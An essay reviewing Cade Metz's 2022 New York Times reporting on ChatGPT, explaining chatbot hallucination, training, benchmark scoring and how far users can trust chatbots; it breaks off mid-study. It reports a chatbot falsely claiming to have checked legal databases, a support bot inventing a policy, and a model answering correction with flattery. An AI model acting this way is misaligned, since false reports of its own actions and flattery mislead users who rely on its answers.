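# Cade Metz's reporting on the launch of ChatGPT and whether chatbots can be trusted

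## What Metz reported in December 2022, and whom he quoted

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers in conversation. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it on November 30, 2022. Ten days later, Cade Metz (2022) reported in the New York Times article *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?* that the new programs wrote clear, confident prose on almost any subject, and that some of it was false.

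The American radio program Fresh Air introduced Metz as a technology reporter who had been writing about AI for years and as the author of *Genius Makers* (2021), a book about the people who brought the technology to Google and Facebook. According to a note under the headline, the article grew out of months of conversations with scientists who build chatbots and people who use them. ChatGPT was ten days old, so he must have spent most of those months on other systems, which helps explain why Google's LaMDA takes up so much of the piece.

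### The technology and the companies

All the systems in the article are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs examples through the function and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the output. Metz's example is a network that learns to recognize a cat by finding patterns in thousands of cat photos.

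A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The Conversation, in an explainer from that November, compared the training to a fill-the-blank guessing game that the model plays again and again. The mathematics is short. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper behind OpenAI's first GPT model, chose parameters Θ to maximize

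L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token (a word or piece of a word) at position i in the training text, and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. The sum is large when the model gives the actual next token a high probability at every position. To write, the trained model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Jeremy Howard, the researcher who appears at the start of Metz's article, later gave an intuition for how learning to guess missing words could produce a program that explains black holes. His example, in the essay *What on earth is going on with AI?*, written after the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, is a sentence about a law "signed into law in 1956 by US President", with the name missing. He reasoned that the most practical way to fill such gaps reliably is to learn something about laws, dates and presidents.

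OpenAI (2022) wrote that it was releasing ChatGPT as a free research preview to get feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool among OpenAI staff on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had over a million users in five days. Kevin Roose, a colleague of Metz's, credited that figure to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in a column that ISPR reprinted as *ChatGPT, the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public*. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, could trace it only to a tweet by the chief executive, Sam Altman. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt the number but pointed out that it was imprecise and came from someone with a product to promote. Metz wrote that more than a million people had used ChatGPT and gave no source.

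Google also had a conversational model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), but had not opened it to everyone. People could register for an app, AI Test Kitchen, which Google was rolling out gradually (Google, 2022). According to EBSCO's reference entry, policymakers, researchers and academics got access first. Most people who had heard of LaMDA knew of it because a Google engineer had claimed that it was sentient. Metz wrote that it was not, and Fortune (2022) reported that experts ridiculed the idea.

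Meta, the parent company of Facebook, opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, on November 15, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and closed it on November 17. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model was trained on papers, reference works and knowledge bases. On a test of technical knowledge such as equations, it scored 68.2%, against 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. While the demo was open, users found that Galactica produced references to papers that did not exist, sometimes under the names of real scientists, and that it wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. These examples come from an MIT Technology Review article that the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes at length in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work he hypes* (2022).

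Metz wrote one sentence about Galactica, calling it a chatbot and saying that Meta removed the preview because it repeatedly generated incorrect and biased information. "Chatbot" is a stretch for a system that Meta promoted for summarizing papers and writing scientific code. Meta's statement at the time mentioned only feedback as a reason for the removal. But a year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company wanted to make sure "people were not misled into using it", which is close to Metz's explanation. Pineau also maintained that Galactica made things up less often than other models did. She thought the problem was that Meta had released a research project and the public judged it as a product. The public accepted ChatGPT even though it also made things up.

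### The article from beginning to end

Metz begins with Howard telling his 7-year-old daughter to ask ChatGPT whatever came to mind. She asked what trigonometry is used for, where black holes come from and why hens sit on their eggs, and ChatGPT answered in clear, well-punctuated prose. When she asked for a program to predict the path of a thrown ball, it wrote one. Within days Howard came to see the chatbot as a personal tutor, though one his daughter should not always believe.

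Metz then compares the new systems to digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa, but says they are better at working out what a person wants. He reports that "many experts", none of them named, expect chatbots to reinvent or replace search engines. For an enthusiastic view, he quotes Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box.

Metz then warns that the chatbots write with what looks like complete confidence but mix fact with fiction and sometimes fail at simple arithmetic. His evidence comes from Aaron Margolis, a data scientist in Arlington, Virginia, who had access to LaMDA. Margolis compared its output to a film by Aaron Sorkin, the screenwriter of *The Social Network*, because it was partly true and partly not. He had both LaMDA and ChatGPT talk as Mark Twain, and both got facts wrong. Metz reports that researchers call this "hallucination", meaning that a model produces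 a false statement as if it were fact.

Metz doesn't explain neural networks and language models until about halfway through the article. He writes that Google and labs like OpenAI began building large language models in about 2017, and that the models' skill surprised many of the people who built them. One user had asked for a "Seinfeld" scene in which Jerry learns a sorting algorithm, and got one.

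Metz next describes, somewhat imprecisely, how OpenAI refined ChatGPT. He writes that the system asked the people testing it to rate its responses, and that those ratings then shaped its behavior. According to OpenAI's launch post, "AI trainers" held conversations with the chatbot and ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI also wanted feedback from the public, but the rankings it describes came before the release. A reader of Metz's version could easily and mistakenly conclude that the million new users had already trained ChatGPT.

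Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, then claims that the method lets the model admit its mistakes. Metz cites the company's own warnings about errors, brings up Galactica, and adds that no company controls this technology because the ideas, papers and code have circulated freely for years. Howard returns at the end to warn of propaganda by millions of bots posing as people. Over the course of the article, the danger shifts from a program that gets things wrong while helping a child to a person who uses such programs to deceive.

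The Times gave the article two headlines. The one on the web is a question, and the line beneath it promises upheaval for search, marketing and homework before it mentions misinformation. In print, on the front of Section B, the headline was "Chat Bots Can Amaze, But Also Lie". That answers the question, and it goes further than the reporting does. To lie is to assert what you believe to be false, usually in order to deceive. Metz describes something else, a system that reshapes what it has learned "with no regard for whether it is true". (Newspaper reporters often do not write their own headlines, so the word may not be his.)

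### The four people quoted

Howard is the only one of the four whom Metz introduces as an AI researcher. He knew from his own work how people build language models, and he had spent several days watching a child use one. He had no part in making ChatGPT. His closing warning was about a long-standing concern. He and his wife, Rachel Thomas, had included a lesson on ethics and society in every course they produced. He is harsher about ChatGPT in his later essay than in anything Metz quotes. He recalls that he was very impressed and used it in homeschooling, but that its answers were "too often incorrect and rarely showed much insight".

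Margolis gave two rival systems the same task and checked the results. Although the article introduces him modestly, every specific factual error it reports comes from his test. The sample is tiny, but a reader could look up each mistake.

Levie was in a position to know what businesses might want from a chatbot, but he had no special authority on its accuracy. He said a computer can now answer any question "in a way that makes sense to a human". This is a claim about fluency and doesn't really address accuracy, because a false answer can also make perfect sense.

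Murati was the only person Metz quoted who had inside knowledge of how OpenAI trained the model, and she also had the most reason to present it well. She said that the model could admit when it was wrong, reject inappropriate requests and challenge incorrect premises, abilities that OpenAI had already listed in its launch post in nearly the same words. In the post, OpenAI also explained why false answers were hard to fix, but the article does not include that explanation.

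Metz quoted two people who had tried the chatbots closely, one who had helped to build one, and one who hoped to do business with them, which made the article concrete. The chatbot errors it describes were reported by an admirer of LaMDA who was "consistently amazed" by its conversation, so they are harder to dismiss as an opponent's complaints. But the article quotes no academic critic of language models, though such critics were easy to find. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, had published a paper with Alexander Koller in 2020 on the limits of these models, which Weil later made the starting point of a profile in New York magazine. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field, had said publicly in June that the language of systems like LaMDA "doesn't actually mean anything at all".

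Critics like these would have argued that if a system has no regard for truth, its errors may follow from the way it works, and refinement may not remove them. Metz states the premise in passing, in his own voice, but quotes nobody who draws the conclusion, and the only person he quotes on the remedy is an executive of the company selling it. He also quotes no misinformation specialist or schoolteacher, although the line under the headline raises both subjects.

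### Did Howard's work inspire ChatGPT?

Metz credits Howard, whom he calls a data scientist and professor, with work that "inspired the creation of ChatGPT and similar technologies", but does not say what the work was. The Japan Times carried the article, including that phrase, two days later.

Howard and Ruder (2018) proposed ULMFiT in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. Programs that sorted text, for instance into favorable and unfavorable film reviews, usually had to learn each task from scratch, which took a great many labeled examples. To avoid this, Howard and Ruder first trained a language model to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. They then continued the training on text from the task at hand, such as film reviews, so that the model picked up its vocabulary and style. Finally, they added layers that turned the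 model's internal state into a label, and trained those layers on the labeled examples.

The later training can wipe out what a model learned earlier, so Howard and Ruder changed the lower layers of the network more slowly than the upper ones. In the last stage, they also released the layers for training one at a time, from the top down. The method cut errors by 18 to 24% on most of six standard datasets. On film reviews, with 100 labeled examples and 50,000 unlabeled ones, it did as well as a model trained from scratch on 100 times as much data.

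OpenAI soon acknowledged its debt to ULMFiT, Howard and Ruder's method. When Alec Radford announced the first GPT in June 2018, the post on OpenAI's site stated that the work "extends ULMFiT", and in the accompanying paper Radford and colleagues named ULMFiT among the methods closest to their own. Both methods train a language model on general text, then adapt the whole model to a task.

Both the post and the paper also credit earlier work by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le. Howard and Ruder name Dai and Le as the first to propose fine-tuning a language model, in 2015, though Weng's *Generalized Language Models* credits Howard and Ruder's own ULMFiT. Howard and Ruder also cite an earlier result from Radford's team, a model that learned to detect sentiment just by predicting text. In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, Ruder treats ULMFiT, the first GPT and ELMo as parts of one shift toward training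 whole models in advance.

GPT's biggest borrowing was the Transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. ULMFiT had used an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary in which distant words tend to fade. A Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones in its window, which was 512 tokens for GPT, so it can connect words that are far apart. Radford and colleagues gave this as their reason for the change. They trained GPT on more than 7,000 unpublished books for a month on eight graphics processors, whereas Howard recalls training his first version overnight on one. GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, including question answering and commonsense reasoning, which ULMFiT had not attempted.

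ChatGPT came more than four years after ULMFiT. OpenAI built it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, using example conversations and human rankings of answers, and its launch post does not mention ULMFiT. In his own essay, Howard claims less for his work than Metz's phrase does. He writes that ULMFiT "was largely forgotten" by the time the field rediscovered fine-tuning, and that people generally did not use its recipes. He even overstates the break with ULMFiT. He remembers GPT as not using fine-tuning at all, but the first GPT relied on it for its main results.

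"Inspired" is fair for the first GPT if Howard shares the credit, but it is too strong for ChatGPT. "Helped inspire the models behind ChatGPT" would have been accurate. The difference matters a little because the article's phrase is Howard's main credential, and he is the first and last person quoted.

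## Why fluent answers can be false

Aaron Margolis asked each chatbot to talk with him as Mark Twain. LaMDA described a meeting between Twain and Levi Strauss and said that Twain had worked for the jeans maker in San Francisco in the mid-1800s. The two men lived in the city at the same time, but Twain never worked for Strauss. ChatGPT said that the title frog in a short story could talk, a mistake Metz reports only in a photo caption. The story is presumably "The Celebrated Jumping Frog of Calaveras County", in which the frog never speaks.

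Both answers were fluent, meaning clear, grammatical and assured. Anyone can judge fluency from the text alone, but plausibility also depends on what the reader already knows. The job with Strauss would seem plausible to almost anyone, since the city and the period are right. The talking frog would seem plausible only to someone who had not read the story. Neither fluency nor plausibility makes an answer true, and a reader usually has to look outside the conversation to check it.

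Made-up claims are hardest to catch when they are surrounded by true details. Metz and his colleague Karen Weise gave another example in The New York Times' *When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate* (2023). Asked when the paper had first reported on artificial intelligence, ChatGPT gave a date in July 1956 and the headline of a nonexistent article about a real conference at Dartmouth College.

Margolis asked the chatbots to impersonate Mark Twain, a humorist famous for tall tales, so his test called for some invention. A plain question about Twain's employers would have tested accuracy better. Still, neither chatbot marked its invention as fiction, and a child could have copied either answer into a school report.

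### "Lie", "hallucination" or "bullshit"

Metz's own phrase, "no regard for whether it is true", describes chatbots better than the print headline's "lie" or the researchers' word, "hallucination". "Hallucination" implies an error of perception, such as hearing voices in an empty room, but a chatbot just takes in text and produces more text. Metz's description is close to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar knows the truth and tries to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't know or care what the truth is.

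Two biologists, Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, argued for Frankfurt's word, "bullshit", in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023). They preferred "confabulation", the psychiatric term for unknowingly filling a gap in memory with a false recollection, to "hallucination". But both words refer to a malfunction in medicine, and they thought nothing had malfunctioned when ChatGPT claimed that 2.5 billion people live on Mars. The program is designed to produce plausible replies, and it guesses when it lacks relevant training data. Bergstrom and Ogbunu answered the objection that bullshitting requires intent, which a program lacks, by arguing that the intent can belong to the people who built it, if they set out to impress users without taking care that its replies are true.

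That answer accuses the company instead of the program. OpenAI had tried to make its model more truthful and had published a list of the model's faults, so "without taking care" is too strong for ChatGPT, although the company released it without fixing those faults.

A later Scientific American essay, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, extends the argument by claiming that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right, because it produces humanlike text in the same way whether or not the answer is true. If so, a run of correct answers doesn't show that the program has begun to check its facts. But "bullshitting" then describes every answer, so it can't single out the false ones as "hallucination" does. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) rejects "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", arguing that none of these mental metaphors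 helps anyone understand the errors.

On April 5, 2023, the software developer Simon Willison tweeted that people had accidentally invented computers that can lie, and several readers objected that a machine has no intentions. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison (2023) agreed that it has none but defended the word "lie". He argued that new users needed to learn quickly that they could not rely on ChatGPT for facts, and that "ChatGPT will lie to you" would teach them this faster than an explanation of confabulation.

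Willison was right about the urgency, but the word "lie" is also somewhat misleading for users. People watch for lies where the speaker has something to gain. A chatbot has nothing to gain from a false story about Twain's employment, so someone on guard against a liar would probably believe it. "Hallucination" has lost much of its link to perception. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes a Merriam-Webster definition that covers any "plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm.

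### Where the false statements come from

Metz explains the false answers in half a sentence, writing that LaMDA's inventions were to be expected from a system trained on vast amounts of information from the internet. This accounts for copied errors, since a model may well repeat a false claim that many people have posted, but not for the claim that Twain worked for Strauss, unless someone had posted that too. Metz also writes that chatbots reshape what they have learned into something new, which is a better explanation, but he doesn't mention that the models learn by predicting the next word. He explained this to readers in February 2023.

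That November he reported on a test in which copying from the internet could not be the main problem. As Metz, in *Chatbots May ‘Hallucinate’ More Often Than Many Realize*, describes it, a start-up called Vectara looked at how often chatbots make things up even in situations designed to prevent it. The company gave them news articles to summarize, so everything they needed was in front of them. They still invented information at least 3% of the time, and one Google system did so 27% of the time. Metz pointed out that the chatbots were not repeating falsehoods from elsewhere on the internet. They were getting the summary wrong. (Vectara sells a service that retrieves information from companies' own documents, so it had a commercial interest in the problem, but it published its method.)

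Next-word prediction helps explain such errors. The training formula measures only how well the model predicts the next token, not whether the text is true. Developers also usually let the model occasionally pick a less likely token so the prose sounds more natural. In a passage about Twain in San Francisco, the name of almost any well-known local businessman could plausibly follow "worked for". Once the model has written "Levi Strauss", it predicts the rest of the anecdote based on that name.

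Even this is not the whole explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model fitted to the patterns of language will produce some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their proof compares writing a true statement with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones:

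err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false. The term err_iiv ("is it valid") is the model's error rate on the simpler task, when half the examples are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and ordinary training keeps it small.

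For example, each person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training text contains no clue to someone's birthday, the model can do no better than chance at telling right dates from wrong ones, so err_iiv is about 1/2. The formula then gives an err close to 1, which means nearly every date the model gives will be wrong, just as a random guess would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

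The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many pages give it. By the same reasoning, a model should be reliable on Twain's real name and much less so on his minor employers.

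The proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it writes one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues note that people also produce one word at a time. So next-word prediction, the explanation Metz left out, is the usual way of training these models, but it isn't the root cause of the errors. The errors would occur even without false text on the internet, though such text makes the problem worse.

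Metz also mentions that chatbots sometimes fail at simple arithmetic. Those errors can have a different cause. A better method may produce the right answer, though it couldn't supply a birthday the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D.

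None of this makes false answers inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, though it would be poor at conversation. The practical question is how far later training can teach a fluent model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

### What human feedback could fix

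The later training of ChatGPT relied on human judgment, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI first had trainers write sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate them. It then took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked a reply at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. From the rankings it built a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how highly people would probably rate them. Finally, it adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores and repeated the process several times.

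Metz writes that the raters judged whether answers were convincing, useful and truthful, but he doesn't mention that a false answer can be convincing. A trainer who doesn't know Twain's life, and doesn't look it up, may well rank an answer that invents a job with Levi Strauss above a duller one that is true. OpenAI admitted that its trainers had a related bias toward longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which had made the model wordy.

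OpenAI's post gives three reasons why false answers were hard to fix:

- Reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" to check answers against. The reward model knew only what trainers liked.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
- Imitating trainers misled the model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows and the trainers wrote from what they knew. If a trainer confidently names one of Twain's real employers and the model has never learned that fact, the model gets practice in stating things it doesn't know.

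OpenAI credited feedback with substantially reducing untruthful output, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Trainers are likely to recognize those errors, but not errors in obscure biographical details.

Murati claimed that this training let the model "admit when it's wrong". OpenAI's post has a good example for another of her claims, about false premises, but the mistake in it is the user's, not the model's. When the user said that Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015, an earlier model called InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506.

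Admitting its own mistakes could mean that the chatbot backs down when a user corrects it, or that it can tell when it is wrong. ChatGPT could back down, at least sometimes, but that takes no knowledge of the facts, and a program that always backs down will also withdraw correct answers. Readers need a chatbot that can tell when it is wrong, and OpenAI's own post casts doubt on whether ChatGPT can. The company warned that the model might claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly when the user slightly rephrased the question, which would make it a poor judge of its own knowledge.

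Later models had similar trouble. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a study of consultants who challenged answers they believed were wrong. The model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques instead of correcting itself. Murati's "can" was defensible, since the chatbot sometimes did what she described. But Metz placed it straight after his account of the training and gave no example of a failure, so readers could easily have taken it for a safeguard.

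### Why it pays to guess

Chatbots often guess when they could say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a test has 100 questions that a model can only guess at, with a 20% chance of getting each one right. If correct answers earn one point and errors lose nothing, a model that always guesses can expect 20 points, while one that always answers "I don't know" gets zero. Guessing earns the higher score despite producing about 80 false answers. If each error loses a point, the expected score for guessing falls to 20 − 80 = −60, while answering "I don't know" still earns zero.

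With that penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. For any other threshold t, the right penalty is t/(1 − t) points, so to encourage answers only above 90% confidence, a test should deduct nine points per error. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold in their instructions so that a model can adjust to it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they sampled graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

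The arithmetic is not in dispute, but it is less certain that it explains how real chatbots behave. That explanation assumes developers tune their models to do well on these tests. They probably do, since they advertise the scores, but the proof doesn't establish it. The explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, because it spreads the blame over the whole field. And a penalty doesn't remove the drawback OpenAI described in 2022, that a model that declines more often will sometimes withhold a correct answer.

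### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and this test does penalize errors. It consists of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it and refusals count as zero, much as under the one-point penalty above.

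The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were false.

In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Together with the firm's other scores, these rates give the approximate results for every 100 questions:

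| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers but also made the most false statements. It would have beaten both Gemini models on a test that counted only correct answers. With the penalty for false statements, Carbon leads 54 to 48.

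OpenAI's models guess more. GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50% in October, and the rate rose to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol was 55%. A year earlier, Jackson and colleagues had measured 81% for GPT-5, which got 39% of the questions right. The drop suggests progress, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the questions. All the figures come from difficult questions, so they don't show how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

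The gap between 4% and 59% bears on the argument about bullshit. A model with no sensitivity to the truth could not choose which questions to decline so well that it answered 48 correctly and only 2 wrongly. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is accurate. "No regard for whether it is true" was a fair description of the chatbots that Margolis tried, but not of Gemini 4 Argon, whatever one thinks the model understands.

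Metz and Weise returned to the subject in May 2025 with The New York Times' *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (2025). They began with a support bot for the programming tool Cursor, which told customers they could no longer use Cursor on more than one computer. The company had no such policy, and some customers canceled their accounts before they found out. The article, which IEEE ComSoc's *AI is Getting Smarter, but Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (2025) quotes at length, also reported that hallucination rates were rising for "reasoning" models like DeepSeek-R1.

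That headline has not proved true as a general rule, since Google's latest models guess far less than their leading rivals. But the pattern it describes still occurs. OpenAI's rate rose between October and November 2026 as its model improved overall, and Google's rose from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon while accuracy rose by ten points.

The Times, Metz's employer, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had infringed its copyright by training chatbots on its articles. Both companies deny this, and the case was still in court when the 2025 article appeared. The suit is a reason to check the paper's later coverage of OpenAI against outside measurements, but it has no bearing on the December 2022 article, which appeared a year before it was filed.

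## What it means to trust a chatbot

Metz never directly answers the question in his headline, "Can You Trust Them?" The question is difficult partly because it mixes a fact about chatbots, their reliability, with a decision by their users, whether to trust them. Reliability is how often a chatbot's answers to a given kind of question are true. Trust is a user's willingness to believe an answer without checking it. Trust is calibrated when a user relies on a source as much as its reliability on the question at hand justifies.

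Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about well-known science and 50% of the time about minor historical figures. Someone who believes everything it writes will usually be right about the science but wrong about the historical figures half the time. Someone who stops believing it after catching a mistake about a historical figure loses a good source on science. A user who gives every answer the same middling trust will trust it too little on science and too much on historical figures.

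"Don't trust everything it gives you," Howard told his daughter. "It can make mistakes." The advice is sound, but it doesn't tell her which answers to doubt. She could test the program that predicts a ball's path by throwing a ball, but she can't check where black holes come from. At 7, she doesn't know enough to notice a wrong answer, so she has to believe it, reject it or ask her father. Black holes are probably a fairly safe subject, since language models do best on facts that many pages repeat, but she has no way of knowing that. Metz reports that Howard hoped society would learn the same lesson, though most people don't have an AI researcher at home to ask.

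### Five ways to judge a source

In *On trusting chatbots*, P.D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, considers what an adult in the girl's position should do. Magnus has a modest kind of trust in mind. If an online shop lists a product as out of stock, Magnus believes it and acts on it, knowing that the site could be wrong. The question is whether anyone should believe a chatbot even that far without confirmation from another source.

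When we trust people, we usually assume that they know what they are talking about and are sincere. Magnus argues that neither assumption fits a chatbot, because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. Knowing how often a chatbot's answers are true wouldn't help much either, since companies keep changing their chatbots and the rate depends on the topic and the wording of the prompt. Magnus therefore examines five methods people use to judge online claims, and argues that each fails or weakens with a chatbot. The main examples date from 2023 and involve a version of ChatGPT that could not look anything up. Chatbots now search the web and cite pages, which helps with some of the methods.

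People give more weight to an established authority than to a disreputable source. Magnus says a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only what people write, not the world they write about. One objection is that a language model trained on records of the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that this model was trained only on Othello moves, whereas a chatbot's representation of the game would be mixed up with everything else in its training text, including Shakespeare's play. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not do.

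A chatbot that links to a court's own website can borrow the court's authority, but the user has to open the page to see whether it supports the answer. Many don't. In CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), the Northwestern researcher Nick Hagar describes interviews with 20 people who used AI for news. They looked for names such as CNN among the citations, often without clicking, and some reasoned that if they trusted CNN they could trust the chatbot. That doesn't follow. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search and found no significant link between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its answers and came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and came third. (With only six chatbots, a moderate link could easily have gone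 undetected.)

A person's writing style is also some evidence of what they know, because someone who learns to write like a physicist usually picks up some physics in the process. Magnus argues that this connection does not hold for chatbots, and web search does not restore it.

A reader can also check whether an answer is plausible. Magnus thinks this works for rejecting answers but not for accepting them. ChatGPT claimed that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure label from Magnus's own papers, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The last two are clearly wrong because their names don't match the label. But a plausible answer may still be a guess, and a chatbot doesn't reliably mark its guesses as a careful person would.

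Web search can make a chatbot's errors harder to catch. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives an example from the Suzgun test, which asked a chatbot in Hindi what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article behind the question gave the figure as 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that put it at 10–12%. It answered 10%, a number that wouldn't look suspicious to a reader.

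Another method is to test a source on what one already knows and, if it does well, to believe it on the rest. Magnus calls this "calibration", though it is only one way to seek calibrated trust. It works with a human expert because the expert's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT directly about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it replied that it had no information. But if he first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, ChatGPT could answer that well and then write several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. Chatbots with web search are uneven too. In the Suzgun test they averaged 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages, so a bilingual user who tested one in English would expect too much of it in Hindi.

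Finally, a reader can consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus considers consulting several chatbots little better than consulting one, and Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots from all four companies they tested gave similar wrong answers. Magnus also asks why someone who is going to check traditional sources should use a chatbot at all. There is a better answer now, because a chatbot can find those sources quickly, but then the user is trusting the pages and using the chatbot as a search engine.

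Magnus argues that users need a reason they can explain clearly for trusting a chatbot, but doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can never deserve trust. Having read the page a chatbot cites is such a reason. Most of the argument still holds for answers that nobody checks, but Magnus dismisses track records too quickly. Reliability varies with topic, language and wording, but researchers can measure how it varies, and users need that information to calibrate their trust.

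### Would the public learn to be skeptical?

Metz returned to the subject in January 2023, in an article that Jordan News reprinted as *Why AI will get even better at conversation*. Much of it is about Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with imitations of famous people. The company's site carried the notice "Everything Characters say is made up!" Noam Shazeer, one of its founders, said such systems "are not designed for truth". According to the article, Character.AI and other companies were confident the public would accept the flaws of chatbots and "develop a healthy distrust of what they say".

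Jonas Thiel, a German student in the article, noticed that the chatbot's imitation of Adolph Reed, an American political thinker, had turned Reed into "some kind of militant Maoist". Thiel's distrust was healthy because he had been studying left-wing philosophers and knew enough to tell which answer to distrust.

Margaret Mitchell, who had helped start Google's Ethical AI team and had since joined the start-up Hugging Face, warned that without additional guardrails the systems would reflect the biases and "toxic information" already on the web. She was speaking more about bias and abuse than about factual mistakes, but both raise the question of how much protection companies should build in and how much they can leave to users, and Character.AI had a commercial interest in leaving it to users.

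An experiment published in 2026 put the hope to a test. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, divided 477 people among eight versions of a chatbot, or about 60 per version. The chatbot was either more or less conversational, and it came with one of four arrangements for checking its answers:

- no means of checking
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that users could click to check the answer
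- a button that they had to click before going on

In the study described by McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the researchers told participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared list, received a false answer and rated how credible it was. One of the false answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

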